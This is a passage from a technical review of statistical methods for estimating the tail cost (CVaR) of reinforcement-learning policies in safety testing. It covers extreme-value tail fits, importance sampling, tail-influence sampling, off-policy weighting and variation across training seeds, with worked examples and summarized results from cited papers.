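The CVaR formula holds only if ξ is below 1, because otherwise the tail has an infinite mean. The tail's variance is finite only if ξ is below 1/2.

For a worked example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000 episodes cost more than u = 30, and that their excesses have a mean of 12 and a variance of 240. The quickest way to fit a GPD is to match these two moments, which gives

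$$\xi = \frac12\left(1-\frac{12^2}{240}\right) = 0.2, \qquad \beta = 12\,(1-\xi) = 9.6 .$$

At α = 0.01 the ratio p/α is 10, so the VaR is 30 + 48 × (10^0.2 − 1) = 58.1. The CVaR is 58.1 + (9.6 + 0.2 × 28.1)/0.8 = 77.1. The same two parameters give a CVaR at any smaller α, even when the sample contains less than one tail episode at that level.

How far these extrapolations can be trusted depends mostly on ξ. If ξ is estimated by maximum likelihood, the usual alternative to matching moments, its large-sample standard error is (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of excesses. That is 0.12 here, so 0 and 0.4 are both within two standard errors of 0.2. The table shows the CVaR for all three values of ξ, with the mean excess held at 12.

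| α | Tail count in 1,000 episodes | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 | ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 70 | 77 | 87 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 97 | 133 | 201 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 125 | 221 | 487 |

At α = 0.1, the tail consists of exactly the 100 episodes above the threshold, and the fit returns their average. A fit by moments therefore adds nothing to that average until α is smaller than p. As α shrinks further, the estimate depends more and more on a parameter that can be estimated only roughly from 100 excesses.

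### Choosing the threshold

The theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises, so the tail above a low threshold may not yet resemble a GPD, which would bias the estimate. Raising the threshold reduces this bias but leaves fewer excesses, which makes the estimates of ξ and β noisier. More data help only gradually, because the evaluator has to raise the threshold as the sample grows to remove the bias.

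Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, correct for two biases that arise because the true tail above u isn't exactly a GPD. The CVaR formula is wrong even with the best possible ξ and β, and fitting a GPD to the excesses biases the estimates of ξ and β. Both biases depend on how quickly the tail approaches the GPD form as the threshold rises. The method estimates this speed from the sample, uses it to adjust ξ and β, and subtracts an estimate of the remaining error from the CVaR estimate.

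They tested it on 15 heavy-tailed distributions from three families (Burr, Fréchet and half-t), with ξ between 0.4 and about 0.67. For each distribution they drew 1,000 samples of 50,000 values and estimated the CVaR at α = 0.002 from the first 5,000 values, the first 10,000 and so on up to all 50,000, which puts 100 values in the tail. The table gives the root mean square error with all 50,000 values for six of the distributions, as a percentage of the true CVaR.

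| Distribution | ξ | Plain average | Uncorrected fit | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burr (0.38, 4) | 0.66 | 51 | 107 | 39 |
| Burr (3.33, 0.45) | 0.67 | 68 | 10 | 7 |
| Fréchet (1.5) | 0.67 | 37 | 11 | 10 |
| Fréchet (2.5) | 0.4 | 8.4 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Half-t (1.5) | 0.67 | 489 | 14 | 11 |
| Half-t (2.5) | 0.4 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 6.2 |

The corrected fit had the lowest error except in a few cases with 5,000 values. For the Fréchet distribution with ξ = 0.4, the plain average would need more than three times as many episodes to match its accuracy. The gain is largest when the variance is infinite.

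The tail of the Burr distribution in the first row approaches the GPD form very slowly. The uncorrected fit averaged 236 against a true CVaR of 125. The corrected fit averaged 90, which is 28% too low and a serious error in a safety test. The plain average was noisier than the corrected fit but had almost no bias, with a mean of 121. The 95% confidence intervals that Troop and colleagues derive for their estimator contained the true value in only 73% of these samples, compared with 87% to 95% for the other distributions.

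Fitting the tail helps less when the tail is lighter. For exponential costs and a fit to the worst 10% of episodes, the large-sample variance formula in the same paper, with ξ = 0, gives a standard error less than 3% below that of the plain average at α = 0.01 and about 15% below it at α = 0.001. Having to estimate ξ offsets most of the benefit of the extra data.

### Checking the fit

Troop and colleagues choose the threshold with an automatic rule by Bader and colleagues (2018). The candidates are the 20 sample percentiles from the 79th to the 98th. For each candidate, the rule fits a GPD to the excesses above it and computes the Anderson–Darling statistic, which measures the distance between the excesses and the fitted distribution, with extra weight on both ends. A p-value near 0 for this statistic indicates a poor fit. Starting from the lowest candidate, the rule keeps a running average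 of −ln(1 − p-value). It rejects every candidate up to and including the last one at which this average is 0.1 or less, and picks the next one up.

If the rule rejects every candidate threshold, this version uses the highest one anyway. It falls back on the plain average only if the fitted ξ exceeds 0.9 at every candidate, because the CVaR formula grows without bound as ξ approaches 1. Since the chosen threshold may be one the rule rejected, an evaluator should report its p-value along with the threshold.

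A high p-value is weak evidence that a GPD fits when there are few excesses. With 100 episodes per policy, as in the tests of Tetteh and Fleming, a threshold at the 80th percentile leaves 20 excesses. The standard error of ξ is then at least 0.22 for any unbounded tail, and the test would detect only large departures from a GPD.

A second check is to refit the tail at several thresholds. If the GPD form holds above u, both ξ and the CVaR estimate should stay roughly constant as the threshold rises. An evaluator with many stored episodes can also fit the tail to a small part of them and compare the resulting CVaR with the empirical CVaR of the rest. This tests the extrapolation directly, but only for values of α large enough that many of the stored episodes fall in the tail.

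### Fitted tails and trained policies

Most work that combines these fits with trained policies uses them during training. An algorithm that minimises CVaR needs an estimate at every update, and when α is small, the plain average uses only a few episodes. A more stable estimate can lead to a better policy even if its value is wrong, as long as it moves in the right direction when the policy changes, so successful training is only indirect evidence that the estimate is accurate.

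Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024), in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, compared the two estimates in a policy-gradient algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the policy's parameters to lower the estimated CVaR. Their first test drew costs directly from a GPD, so the assumption held exactly. Each estimate used 2,000 costs at α = 0.002, which puts four in the tail. The version with the fitted tail approached the best policy faster, and the difference grew as they raised ξ from 0.4 to 0.8. Once both versions had reached the best policy, their CVaR estimates still had errors, but the fitted tail's were generally smaller, and clearly so at ξ = 0.8.

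In the second test, a bank has sold an option and must choose what share of its exposure to large price moves to hedge, given that hedging is expensive. For reference, Davar and colleagues simulated a million price paths for each of several hedge ratios and averaged the worst 1,000 losses. The best ratio was about 0.60, with a CVaR of 40.37 at α = 0.001. They then ran both algorithms 100 times with 1,000 or 10,000 paths per estimate, which leaves one or ten paths in the tail. The fitted tail gave lower errors for both the hedge ratio and the CVaR, and its advantage was greater with 1,000 paths. Neither algorithm converged to the true optimum, which they attribute to finite-sample bias in both estimates.

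This comes closest to a test of policy evaluation, because it has a reliable reference value. But the reported error is the difference between the current policy's estimated CVaR and the best policy's CVaR, so it combines estimation error with how far the current policy falls short of the best one.

Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, extended the method to neural networks. They trained hedging policies to minimise CVaR at α = 0.001 in a simulated market with rare upward jumps, and compared two versions that differed only in how they estimated CVaR. Over four training runs, the version with the fitted tail improved faster and more consistently for about 15 passes through the training data. After about 20 passes, both versions had a similar CVaR on validation data.

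They then tested the policies on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones. A path counted as extreme if the option's payoff was in the top 0.1%, so collecting 3,000 takes about three million simulations.

| Hedging loss | Ordinary paths, plain average | Ordinary paths, fitted tail | Extreme paths, plain average | Extreme paths, fitted tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
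| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two halves of the table are compatible because a difference of 7.5 on one path in a thousand changes the overall mean by less than 0.01. The advantage on extreme paths persisted with training sets of 50,000 to 400,000 paths.

Even so, Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading the extreme-path result as an equal reduction in overall risk. A policy's CVaR is its average loss over the 0.1% of paths where it loses most, and these may not be the paths with the highest option payoff. The average over any other 0.1% of paths is at most the CVaR, so the 10.03 is only a lower bound on the fitted version's CVaR, which could be as high as its rival's. Because the losses in the table come from simulated paths, they measure how good the policies are, not how accurate the fitted CVaR was.

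The nearest application to safety tasks is *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which fits a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD) to cumulative costs during training and constrains a high quantile of the fitted tail. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, with a cost budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The threshold is the mean cost, which is low by the standards of extreme value theory. On the training data, the GPD matched the tail more closely than a Gaussian did, measured by the largest gap between the fitted and observed distributions, but it fitted poorly where extreme costs were hardly higher than normal ones.

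They report that training still works with as few as 10 or 20 samples per fit. Their evidence is that average cost stayed within budget, which can happen even when the fitted estimate is far off. They also found the fit overly sensitive to single extreme values unless they added reweighted data from earlier policies. A Gaussian is a weak baseline for comparison, and the experiment doesn't test what an evaluator wants to know, which is whether the fitted CVaR is closer to the truth than the average of the worst episodes.

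### Do episodic costs have such a tail?

Losses on an option have no natural maximum and vary continuously. Safety costs usually differ on both counts.

A capped cost can't have a positive ξ in the limit, because a positive ξ implies an unbounded tail. Yet the bias correction above assumes a positive ξ, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin's code raises any negative estimate to zero. This mismatch does little harm if the cap is far above the costs that matter. In the worked example with ξ = 0.4, costs above the cap of 1,000 contribute only about 30 of the 487 at α = 0.0001, and the evaluator can remove them by cutting off the fitted tail at the cap. The mismatch matters more when many failures have costs near the cap, as when a robot gets stuck in a hazard zone until time runs out.

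Whole-number costs don't strictly satisfy the theorem either. If the maximum is 1,000, every excess over a threshold of 999 equals 1, and no GPD puts all its probability on a single value. Rounding is harmless if the excesses spread over hundreds of values, but not if they are all between 1 and 5. For the 90/10 policy, all excesses over a given threshold are identical, so the moment formula for ξ divides by zero.

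When many episodes have zero cost, few are left for fitting the tail. In the SAC-Lagrangian test from the opening section, the worst 30 of 300 episodes accounted for about 99% of the total cost. The plain average at α = 0.1 already uses those 30, and lowering the threshold for the tail fit would add only episodes with almost no cost.

The most serious problem is that a policy can fail in more than one way. Suppose a robot usually clips the edges of hazards, with exponential costs of mean 10, but gets stuck in one episode out of 1,000, at a cost of 800. The true CVaR is 131 at α = 0.01 and 800 at α = 0.001. A sample of 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of including none in which the robot gets stuck. The fit then describes the minor violations well but gives CVaRs of only about 56 and 79 at these two levels. Goodness-of-fit checks would not reveal the error, because exponential costs follow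 a GPD exactly.

If the robot gets stuck once in the sample, a typical fit by moments to the worst 100 episodes gives a conditional value-at-risk of about 330 at α = 0.001, while the plain average gives the correct value, 800. The fit is too low because it spreads the one large cost over a smooth tail, which includes many intermediate costs that the robot never incurs.

The theorem doesn't exclude such a policy. It applies only above some high enough threshold, and here that threshold lies above all the minor violations. No statistic of minor violations can show how often a different kind of failure occurs or how large its cost is. An evaluator who can tell failure types apart in the episode logs could fit a tail to the common type and use the binomial limit from the previous section for unseen types. After 1,000 episodes without a serious failure, that limit allows for a failure probability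 of 0.3%. If the cost of an episode is capped at 1,000, such failures alone could contribute about 300 to the CVaR at α = 0.01.

### Extrapolating from a graded score

A tail fit works better if every trial yields a measure of how close it came to failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such a measure to predict whether a language model will misbehave in a large deployment when it hasn't done so in a small test. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. This probability can be informative even when it is tiny and no sampled answer is harmful.

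They convert each probability q to a score, −ln(−ln q), and plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score. Extreme value theory suggests that the far end of this plot is roughly straight, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores and extrapolate to as many as about 1,000 times the original number of queries.

In tests on requests for dangerous substances, with 100 to 1,000 test queries and 10,000 to 90,000 deployment queries, the forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the scores. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that relying on ten points makes the forecast sensitive to the test set, that the test set may be too small to reach the true tail, and that they assume deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries.

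Episodic cost doesn't measure how close the many episodes with zero cost came to failure. A designer could record a score that does, such as the robot's smallest distance to a hazard in each episode, and fit a tail to that. This would give information about near misses, but only for the kinds of failure the designer thought to measure.

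## Can the evaluator choose what to sample and so need fewer runs?

Most episodes in an ordinary test have costs below the VaR and add little to a tail estimate. An evaluator who controls the simulator can make dangerous conditions more common in the test than in use, then weight each episode to correct for the change. This technique is called importance sampling.

### Weighting the episodes

The evaluator must be able to control some of an episode's conditions and know how often they occur in ordinary use. Many simulators allow both. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Chow and colleagues (2022) use a maze in which a guard watches part of the shortest route in 20% of episodes and demands a random payment. Their method learns under which conditions the current policy does badly and samples those more often. They use it to train policies, but the weights that correct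 for this oversampling also work in a test.

Let p be the ordinary probability of an episode's conditions and q their probability in the test. The episode's weight, or likelihood ratio, is w = p/q. Given the conditions, the rest of the episode follows the same dynamics and policy in both cases, so its probability cancels.

To find the VaR, the evaluator sorts the n episodes from most to least costly and adds up their weights until the total reaches αn. The cost at that point is the estimated VaR, $\hat v$, and the CVaR estimate is

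$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \hat v + \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,(C_i-\hat v)^+ .$$

If all weights are 1, this is the plain estimate. Sun and Hong (2010), in *Asymptotic representations for importance-sampling estimators...*, derived its large-sample variance,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_q\big[w\,(C-v)^+\big]}{\alpha^2 n} ,$$

where v is the true VaR and the subscript q means that episodes come from the test distribution. They assume a smooth, positive cost density around the VaR and weights that are not too large in the tail. The mean of $w(C-v)^+$ is the same for every valid choice of q. Its mean square equals the ordinary average of $w\,((C-v)^+)^2$, so the variance is lower than in a plain test whenever all episodes beyond the VaR have weights below 1. The same condition also lowers the variance of the VaR estimate.

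Suppose a hazard appears in 1% of episodes. The cost is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 with the hazard and is 0 without it. The evaluator runs 1,000 episodes and includes the hazard in each with a probability of 50%. Episodes with the hazard then have a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and those without it have a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. At α = 0.005, αn is 5, so a plain test would average its five worst episodes. The weighted test averages its 250 worst, because 250 hazard episodes have a total weight of 5.

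| α | True CVaR | Standard error, plain test | Standard error, hazard in half the episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 18.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.005 | 750 | 129 | 16.5 |

A relative standard error of 5% at α = 0.1 would take about 52,900 plain episodes but only about 670 weighted ones.

Including the hazard in exactly 500 episodes, instead of leaving the number to chance, lowers the standard error at α = 0.1 from 2.0 to 1.3. He and Owen (2014), in *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling*, recommend fixing the counts because it never increases the variance. If the number is left to chance, dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n raises the standard error from 2.0 to 3.4. *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations* (2025) explains that normalising the weights this way limits accuracy even with the best possible q, whereas ordinary weights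 have no such limit for quantities that are never negative.

The weights also depend on the assumed frequency of the hazard. If the hazard actually appears in 2% of episodes, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, but the test will still give about 50, and running more episodes won't reveal the error.

### Choosing the test distribution

In theory, the best test draws each episode with a probability proportional to its ordinary probability times its excess over the VaR. If the VaR is known, every term in the sum is then the same, so the estimate has zero variance. But the evaluator would already need to know the CVaR to set up this test.

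*A General Framework of Importance Sampling...* (Sun and Hong, 2009) proposes a more practical choice, exponential twisting. This method multiplies the density of the cost by $e^{\theta C}$, rescales the result, and chooses θ so that the new mean equals the VaR. Sun and Hong prove that this lowers the variance of both the VaR and the CVaR estimate. For exponential costs with mean 10 and α = 0.1, the new distribution is exponential with mean 23.0, and the standard error of the CVaR estimate from 100 draws falls from 4.4 to 1.5.

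That calculation works because the cost has a known distribution. In a robot simulation, the evaluator controls the weather or the position of obstacles but sees the cost only at the end of the episode. *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation* (2021) points out that efficient schemes often rely on knowing the structure of the loss. Without that knowledge, the evaluator has to learn a good test distribution from earlier episodes. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) does this by moving gradually from a less extreme tail level to the intended one.

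### When the evaluator oversamples the wrong conditions

Suppose the hazard is harmless, and the policy instead fails in 1% of the episodes *without* it, at a cost of 1,000 per failure. The true CVaR at α = 0.1 is then 99. An evaluator who is sure the hazard matters includes it in 99% of 1,000 test episodes. Only about ten episodes lack the hazard, and each has a weight of 99. About 90% of such tests contain no failure and give an estimate of 0. Nearly all the others contain one failure and give an estimate of 990. The estimate's variance is 100 times that of a plain test.

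The variance can also be infinite. Suppose wind speed in the simulator is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and strong wind causes high costs. The evaluator raises the mean by 2 to get more strong wind, but also reduces the standard deviation to 0.7. Extreme gusts are then so much rarer in the test than in ordinary use that their weights grow without limit, and the variance is infinite. The estimate can look stable for many runs before one such gust occurs.

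Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed a safeguard: draw a share a of the episodes from the ordinary distribution and the rest from the targeted one. The probability of any episode in the test is then at least a times its ordinary probability, so no weight can exceed 1/a. Applied to the CVaR with a known VaR, the bound that He and Owen give for such mixtures is

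$$\text{variance} \;\le\; \frac{1}{a\,n}\left(\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[(C-v)^+\big]}{\alpha^2} + (1-a)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - v)^2\right).$$

The first term in the brackets, divided by n, is the variance of a plain test. When failures are rare, this term is much larger than the second, so a mixture with a = 0.5 has at most about twice the variance of a plain test. Including the hazard in half of the episodes is already such a mixture, where a is just over 0.5. In the example with the harmless hazard, that design would only have doubled the variance.

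Drawing a larger share of episodes from the ordinary distribution gives more protection but, as *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) notes, makes the test more like plain sampling. *Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (2026) finds a similar trade-off when the evaluator learns the targeted distribution from data. One part of its error bound is the learning error divided by the share of samples drawn from a safe distribution, and the other part grows with that share.

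He and Owen also let the evaluator sample from several targeted distributions, for example one for each known way of failing. They add a regression step that uses the fact that every probability density integrates to 1. With the best regression coefficients, the variance is no higher than it would be using only the episodes from the best of these distributions, and the evaluator doesn't need to know which one is best.

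Oversampling a hazard can still weaken the guarantee against unexpected failures. Suppose all 1,000 episodes have zero cost and no episode can cost more than 1,000. After a plain test, the binomial method gives a 95% upper limit of 30 on the CVaR at α = 0.1. If half of the episodes contained the hazard, the evaluator needs separate limits for episodes with and without it. Splitting the 5% error equally between them gives a combined limit of about 74, of which less than 1 comes from hazard episodes. The limit is higher mainly because only 500 episodes tested the conditions that make up 99% of ordinary use.

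### Sampling single transitions

Some simulators can start from any chosen state. The evaluator can then sample single transitions, each consisting of a cost and a next state, without running the episode that leads there. In *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*, Bourigault and colleagues work out which transitions to sample. They assume a finite list of states and actions, a fixed number of steps, and transition probabilities that don't change during the episode. (They work with rewards, which are converted to costs here.)

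The evaluator fits a model by estimating, for each pair of a state and an action, the probabilities of the possible costs and next states. It then works backwards from the last step to compute the distribution of the total cost, and calculates the CVaR from that distribution. If an episode can reach the same state at several steps, the evaluator uses the same samples for all of them.

The method, called TIS, gives each state–action pair an influence score, which measures how strongly uncertainty about its outcomes affects the CVaR. Let $U_h(s,z)$ be the expected amount by which the cost still to come exceeds z, starting from state s with h steps left. If an episode has already cost x, its remaining cost has to exceed v − x for the total to exceed the VaR v. A sampled transition from pair g, with cost c and next state s′, therefore changes the CVaR estimate by an amount proportional to

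$$\phi_g(c,s') = \frac1\alpha\sum_{h,x} P_{h,x}(g)\Big[\,U_{h-1}(s',\,v-x-c) - \text{average over outcomes of } g\,\Big].$$

Here $P_{h,x}(g)$ is the probability that an episode reaches pair g with h steps left and a cost so far of x. The influence scale $\sigma_g$ is the standard deviation of $\phi_g$ over the possible transitions. It is high if the pair's outcomes vary and the differences matter in the worst episodes.

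With $n_g$ samples from each pair $g$, the variance of the CVaR estimate is approximately the sum of $\sigma_g^2/n_g$. For a fixed total of $N$ samples, this variance is lowest when $n_g$ is proportional to $\sigma_g$, a rule known as Neyman allocation. The minimum is $(\sum_g\sigma_g)^2/N$. For two pairs with scales $\sigma_g$ of 1 and 3, this gives $16/N$, compared with $20/N$ when the samples are split equally.

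Neither the frequency of a state nor the variance of its costs is enough to find these shares. Bourigault and colleagues construct a one-step task with ten equally likely actions. One action costs 1 with probability 0.1 and 4/9 otherwise, and the other nine cost 1/3 or 2/3 with equal probability. All ten have a mean cost of 1/2 and a variance of 1/36. But the VaR at α = 0.1 is 2/3, and only the first action can cost more than that. The best allocation gives almost all the samples to that action, and the resulting estimate has one tenth of the variance it would have under equal sampling.

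In practice, the scales are unknown, so TIS starts with a pilot:

1. Draw the same number of transitions from every pair.
2. Fit the model and calculate the VaR and every $\sigma_g$.
3. Divide the remaining budget in proportion to these scales, but reserve a small part of it for equal sampling.
4. Draw new transitions, discard the pilot and compute the CVaR from the new ones.

As the budget grows, the error approaches that of the best allocation, even when the pilot runs count toward the budget. The proof requires that small errors in the estimated probabilities leave the VaR unchanged, so it does not cover the 90/10 policy at α = 0.1, whose estimated VaR keeps switching between 0 and 100.

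If the pilot misses a rare but costly outcome, the pair responsible looks harmless and gets too few samples. The anchored version of TIS protects against this by averaging the influence-based shares with shares proportional to how often the fitted model visits each pair. Every pair then gets at least half of what either method would give it, so the leading variance is at most twice that of the better method. In the limit of a large budget, it is also at most twice the best possible variance. The protection fails if both methods give the same pair too few samples.

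### Results on small simulated tasks

CliffWalking is a grid of 48 cells with a cliff along one edge. Each step has a cost of 1 and a fall has a cost of 100, and an action moves the walker in the intended direction a third of the time. With episodes of 20 steps, the true CVaR at α = 0.1 is about 813. The task has 149 reachable state–action pairs, so 400 transitions per pair is a total budget of 59,600 transitions, the same number as in 2,980 complete episodes. Bourigault and colleagues repeated each evaluation 500 times.

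| Method | Mean squared error | Typical error in cost units |
|---|---|---|
| Complete episodes | 0.0080 | 8.9 |
| Fitted model, shares by visits | 0.0032 | 5.6 |
| Fitted model, shares by influence on the mean | 0.0023 | 4.8 |
| Fitted model, shares by TIS | 0.0019 | 4.3 |

(The mean squared errors are on a rescaled cost, in which a fall counts as 1.)

TIS had a 76% lower mean squared error than complete episodes with the same amount of sampling. Allocating samples by visits alone already lowered the error by 60%, so much of the gain comes from the fitted model, which reuses each transition at many steps. At 50 transitions per pair, TIS was no better than allocating samples by influence on the mean.

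The second test uses 18 inventory problems, which Bourigault and colleagues specified before running them. A shop reorders stock over eight periods, and disruptions occasionally destroy one to three units. The problems differ in how often disruptions occur, how large they are, and which ordering policy the shop follows. At the largest budget, TIS had a lower error than complete episodes and visit-based allocation in all 18 problems, and it had a lower error than mean-based allocation in 17. Its median error was 0.61 times that of equal sampling, compared with 0.69 for the anchored version and 2.56 for complete episodes.

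### Results on language-model reviews

The next tests treat a language model's review of its own answer as an episode. The model answers a ten-option question from the MMLU-Pro benchmark and states its confidence. Based on that confidence, a fixed rule selects an instruction to reconsider, challenge or verify the answer. The prompt contains only the question, the latest answer and its confidence, and the instruction, so an evaluator can query any of the 91 possible prompts directly. For each of 50 questions, the task is to estimate the average score in the worst 10% of reviews.

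The table shows the mean squared error relative to equal sampling, for reviews of six calls and a budget of 400 queries per prompt.

| Model | Plain TIS | Anchored TIS | Shares by visits | Complete episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.38 | 0.057 | 0.090 | 0.074 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.49 | 0.066 | 0.113 | 0.072 |
| Granite-4.2-8B | 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.126 | 0.107 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.21 | 0.093 | 0.138 | 0.127 |
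| Qwen3-32B | 0.41 | 0.056 | 0.079 | 0.055 |
| GLM-4-32B | 1.77 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.069 |

Plain TIS did worse than equal sampling for two models and worse than complete episodes for all six. For Qwen3-4B, Bourigault and colleagues traced the problem to the pilots. In the worst tenth of cases, the allocation based on the pilots had at least 136 times the lowest possible variance, usually because one important prompt got almost no queries. The anchored version reduced that figure to 5.8.

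A simpler test shows how this happens. It has ten actions that matter equally, each with a 1% chance of the worst outcome. A pilot that samples each action 40 times has a 67% chance of missing that outcome for any given action. Sampling all actions equally is ideal here, and plain TIS had 5.4 times the error of equal sampling.

Since the MMLU-Pro failures prompted the anchored version, its success on those questions is weak evidence. Bourigault and colleagues therefore settled the design before testing it on 50 new FinQA questions about financial reports. A model picks one of eight candidate answers and reviews its choice twice, and the score depends on how far the final number is from the correct answer. At the two largest budgets, the anchored version had 12% to 32% less error than complete episodes for Phi-4-mini, but 1.6 to 2.1 times as much for Qwen3-4B. Doubling the number of calls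 to six widened the advantage for Phi-4-mini, and at 400 queries per prompt the error was 2.4 to 3.4 times lower than with complete episodes. The paper's abstract includes this result but omits that the anchored version still had about twice the error for Qwen3-4B.

All these queries drew from stored response probabilities over a small set of allowed answers. The experiments therefore measure statistical efficiency but don't test reviews in which the model writes freely.

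### When allocation by the mean is enough

If nonzero costs are rarer than α, the CVaR is the mean divided by α, so the same allocation is best for estimating both. Influence on the mean is also easier to estimate from a pilot, because it doesn't depend on the VaR. On FinQA, where severe errors were rare, averaging visit-based shares with mean-based ones beat anchored TIS in 15 of 16 settings and had a slightly lower error in the other. On MMLU-Pro, with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes, failures were more common and anchored TIS beat the averaged shares in 23 of 24 settings.

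The pilot can indicate which case applies. For each question, Bourigault and colleagues take half the sum of the absolute differences between the tail-based and mean-based shares. They use anchored TIS if the median across questions is at least 0.21, and the mean-based mixture otherwise. This rule picked the better or an equally good method in 141 of 148 cases. In four of the seven errors, failures were so rare that the pilot gave a misleadingly large difference.

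A policy that rarely violates its safety limits is like the models on FinQA, so an evaluator with a resettable simulator could start with the mean-based mixture. But robot tasks such as those in Safety-Gymnasium have continuous states, so the evaluator would first have to group those states into a finite number of sets. This grouping adds an approximation error that the guarantees don't cover.

### Using another policy's episodes

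Sometimes the evaluator can't run the new policy at all, for example because a failure could injure someone, but has recorded episodes from an older one. Importance sampling can reuse these if the records include the probability with which the old policy chose each action. The old policy must also have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take. The weight of an episode is

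$$w = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\beta(a_t\mid s_t)} ,$$

where π is the new policy and β the old one. The probabilities of the environment's own transitions cancel. The VaR and CVaR then follow from the weighted episodes as before.

For single decisions, *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves error bounds that grow with the largest possible weight. With a largest weight of 2, a maximum cost of 1,000 and 10,000 recorded decisions, the simplest of these bounds allows a CVaR error of about 1,180 at α = 0.1 and 95% confidence. This is more than the maximum cost, so the bound gives the evaluator no information.

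Longer episodes make the problem much worse, because the weight is a product over all steps. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one chooses the first 60% of the time. The mean squared weight is 1.04 for one step, about 50 for 100 steps and about $10^{17}$ for 1,000 steps. Dividing the number of episodes by this figure gives a rough effective sample size. For 10,000 recorded episodes, that is about 200 if they have 100 steps, and practically zero if they have 1,000. In *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that in the worst case, every method's error in estimating the whole distribution of totals grows at least as fast as the square root of the mean squared weight.

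A deterministic policy is even harder to evaluate, because any episode in which the old policy chose a different action has a weight of zero. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate deterministic policies with continuous actions. A randomised old policy would almost never choose exactly the same action even once, so its records would be useless for this method.

Normalising the weights, or capping the estimated probabilities at 1, keeps the estimated distribution within its valid range but introduces bias. The 2022 paper's main remedy is a "doubly robust" estimator, which predicts the distribution of totals with a fitted model and uses the weighted episodes only to correct the model's errors. This estimator had lower error than weighting alone in the paper's experiments. But if the model is poor, the corrections are large, and the estimator still multiplies them by the same unstable weights.

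## What do training seeds change?

Every method described so far estimates the tail cost of one fixed policy. A training seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the network's initial weights and the actions the system tries while exploring. Training with a different seed produces a different policy, whose tail cost can be much higher or lower even when the algorithm, task and settings are the same.

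Researchers who propose a safety method usually claim that the algorithm will produce policies with acceptable tail costs. More test episodes of one policy can't establish this. After a million episodes, an evaluator knows that policy's CVaR almost exactly, but has still sampled only one of the policies the algorithm can produce.

### Risk across episodes and risk across training runs

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define a separate measure for each question. CVaR across rollouts runs one trained policy many times and averages its worst results. CVaR across runs takes one score from each training run, its final performance, and averages the worst of those. (They work with rewards, so their tail is the low end. Here it is converted to costs.)

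A run's score is its mean or median performance, so the across-run measure can miss a tail inside each policy. Suppose an algorithm produces ten copies of the 90/10 policy from the opening section, which costs 100 in 10% of episodes and 0 otherwise. Every run has a mean cost of 10, so the CVaR across runs is 10, while each policy's own CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100. Now suppose that nine policies always cost 0 and the tenth always costs 100. No policy varies from one episode to the next, but the CVaR across runs is 100. In both cases 10% of all episodes cost 100, so the two can't be told apart from a combined list of episode costs. Testing each policy and discarding the bad one works only in the second case, because in the first all ten policies have the same tail.

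Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms on simulated robot tasks, with 30 training runs per task and 30 rollouts of each final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance. SAC beat TD3 on every reliability measure taken during training, including CVaR across runs, but both did relatively poorly on the measures for fixed policies. An algorithm can therefore train reliably and still produce policies whose results vary a lot between episodes. The individual figures are noisy, since at α = 0.1 a CVaR over 30 values averages only the worst three. The study's Atari data have five training runs per game, so for any α up to 0.2 the CVaR across runs is the score of the worst run.

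### Three summaries of several seeds

Suppose an evaluator has run several trained policies for the same number of episodes each. Three common ways to summarize the tail in one number are to average the policies' CVaRs, to pool all the episodes and compute a single CVaR, and to report the highest CVaR of any policy. The table compares them at α = 0.1, using exact values.

| Policies | Average of CVaRs | Pooled CVaR | Worst seed |
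|---|---|---|---|
| A always costs 0; B costs 100 in 20% of episodes | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| A always costs 50; B costs 100 in 5% of episodes | 50 | 62.5 | 50 |
| Nine always cost 0; one costs 100 in 10% of episodes | 10 | 10 | 100 |

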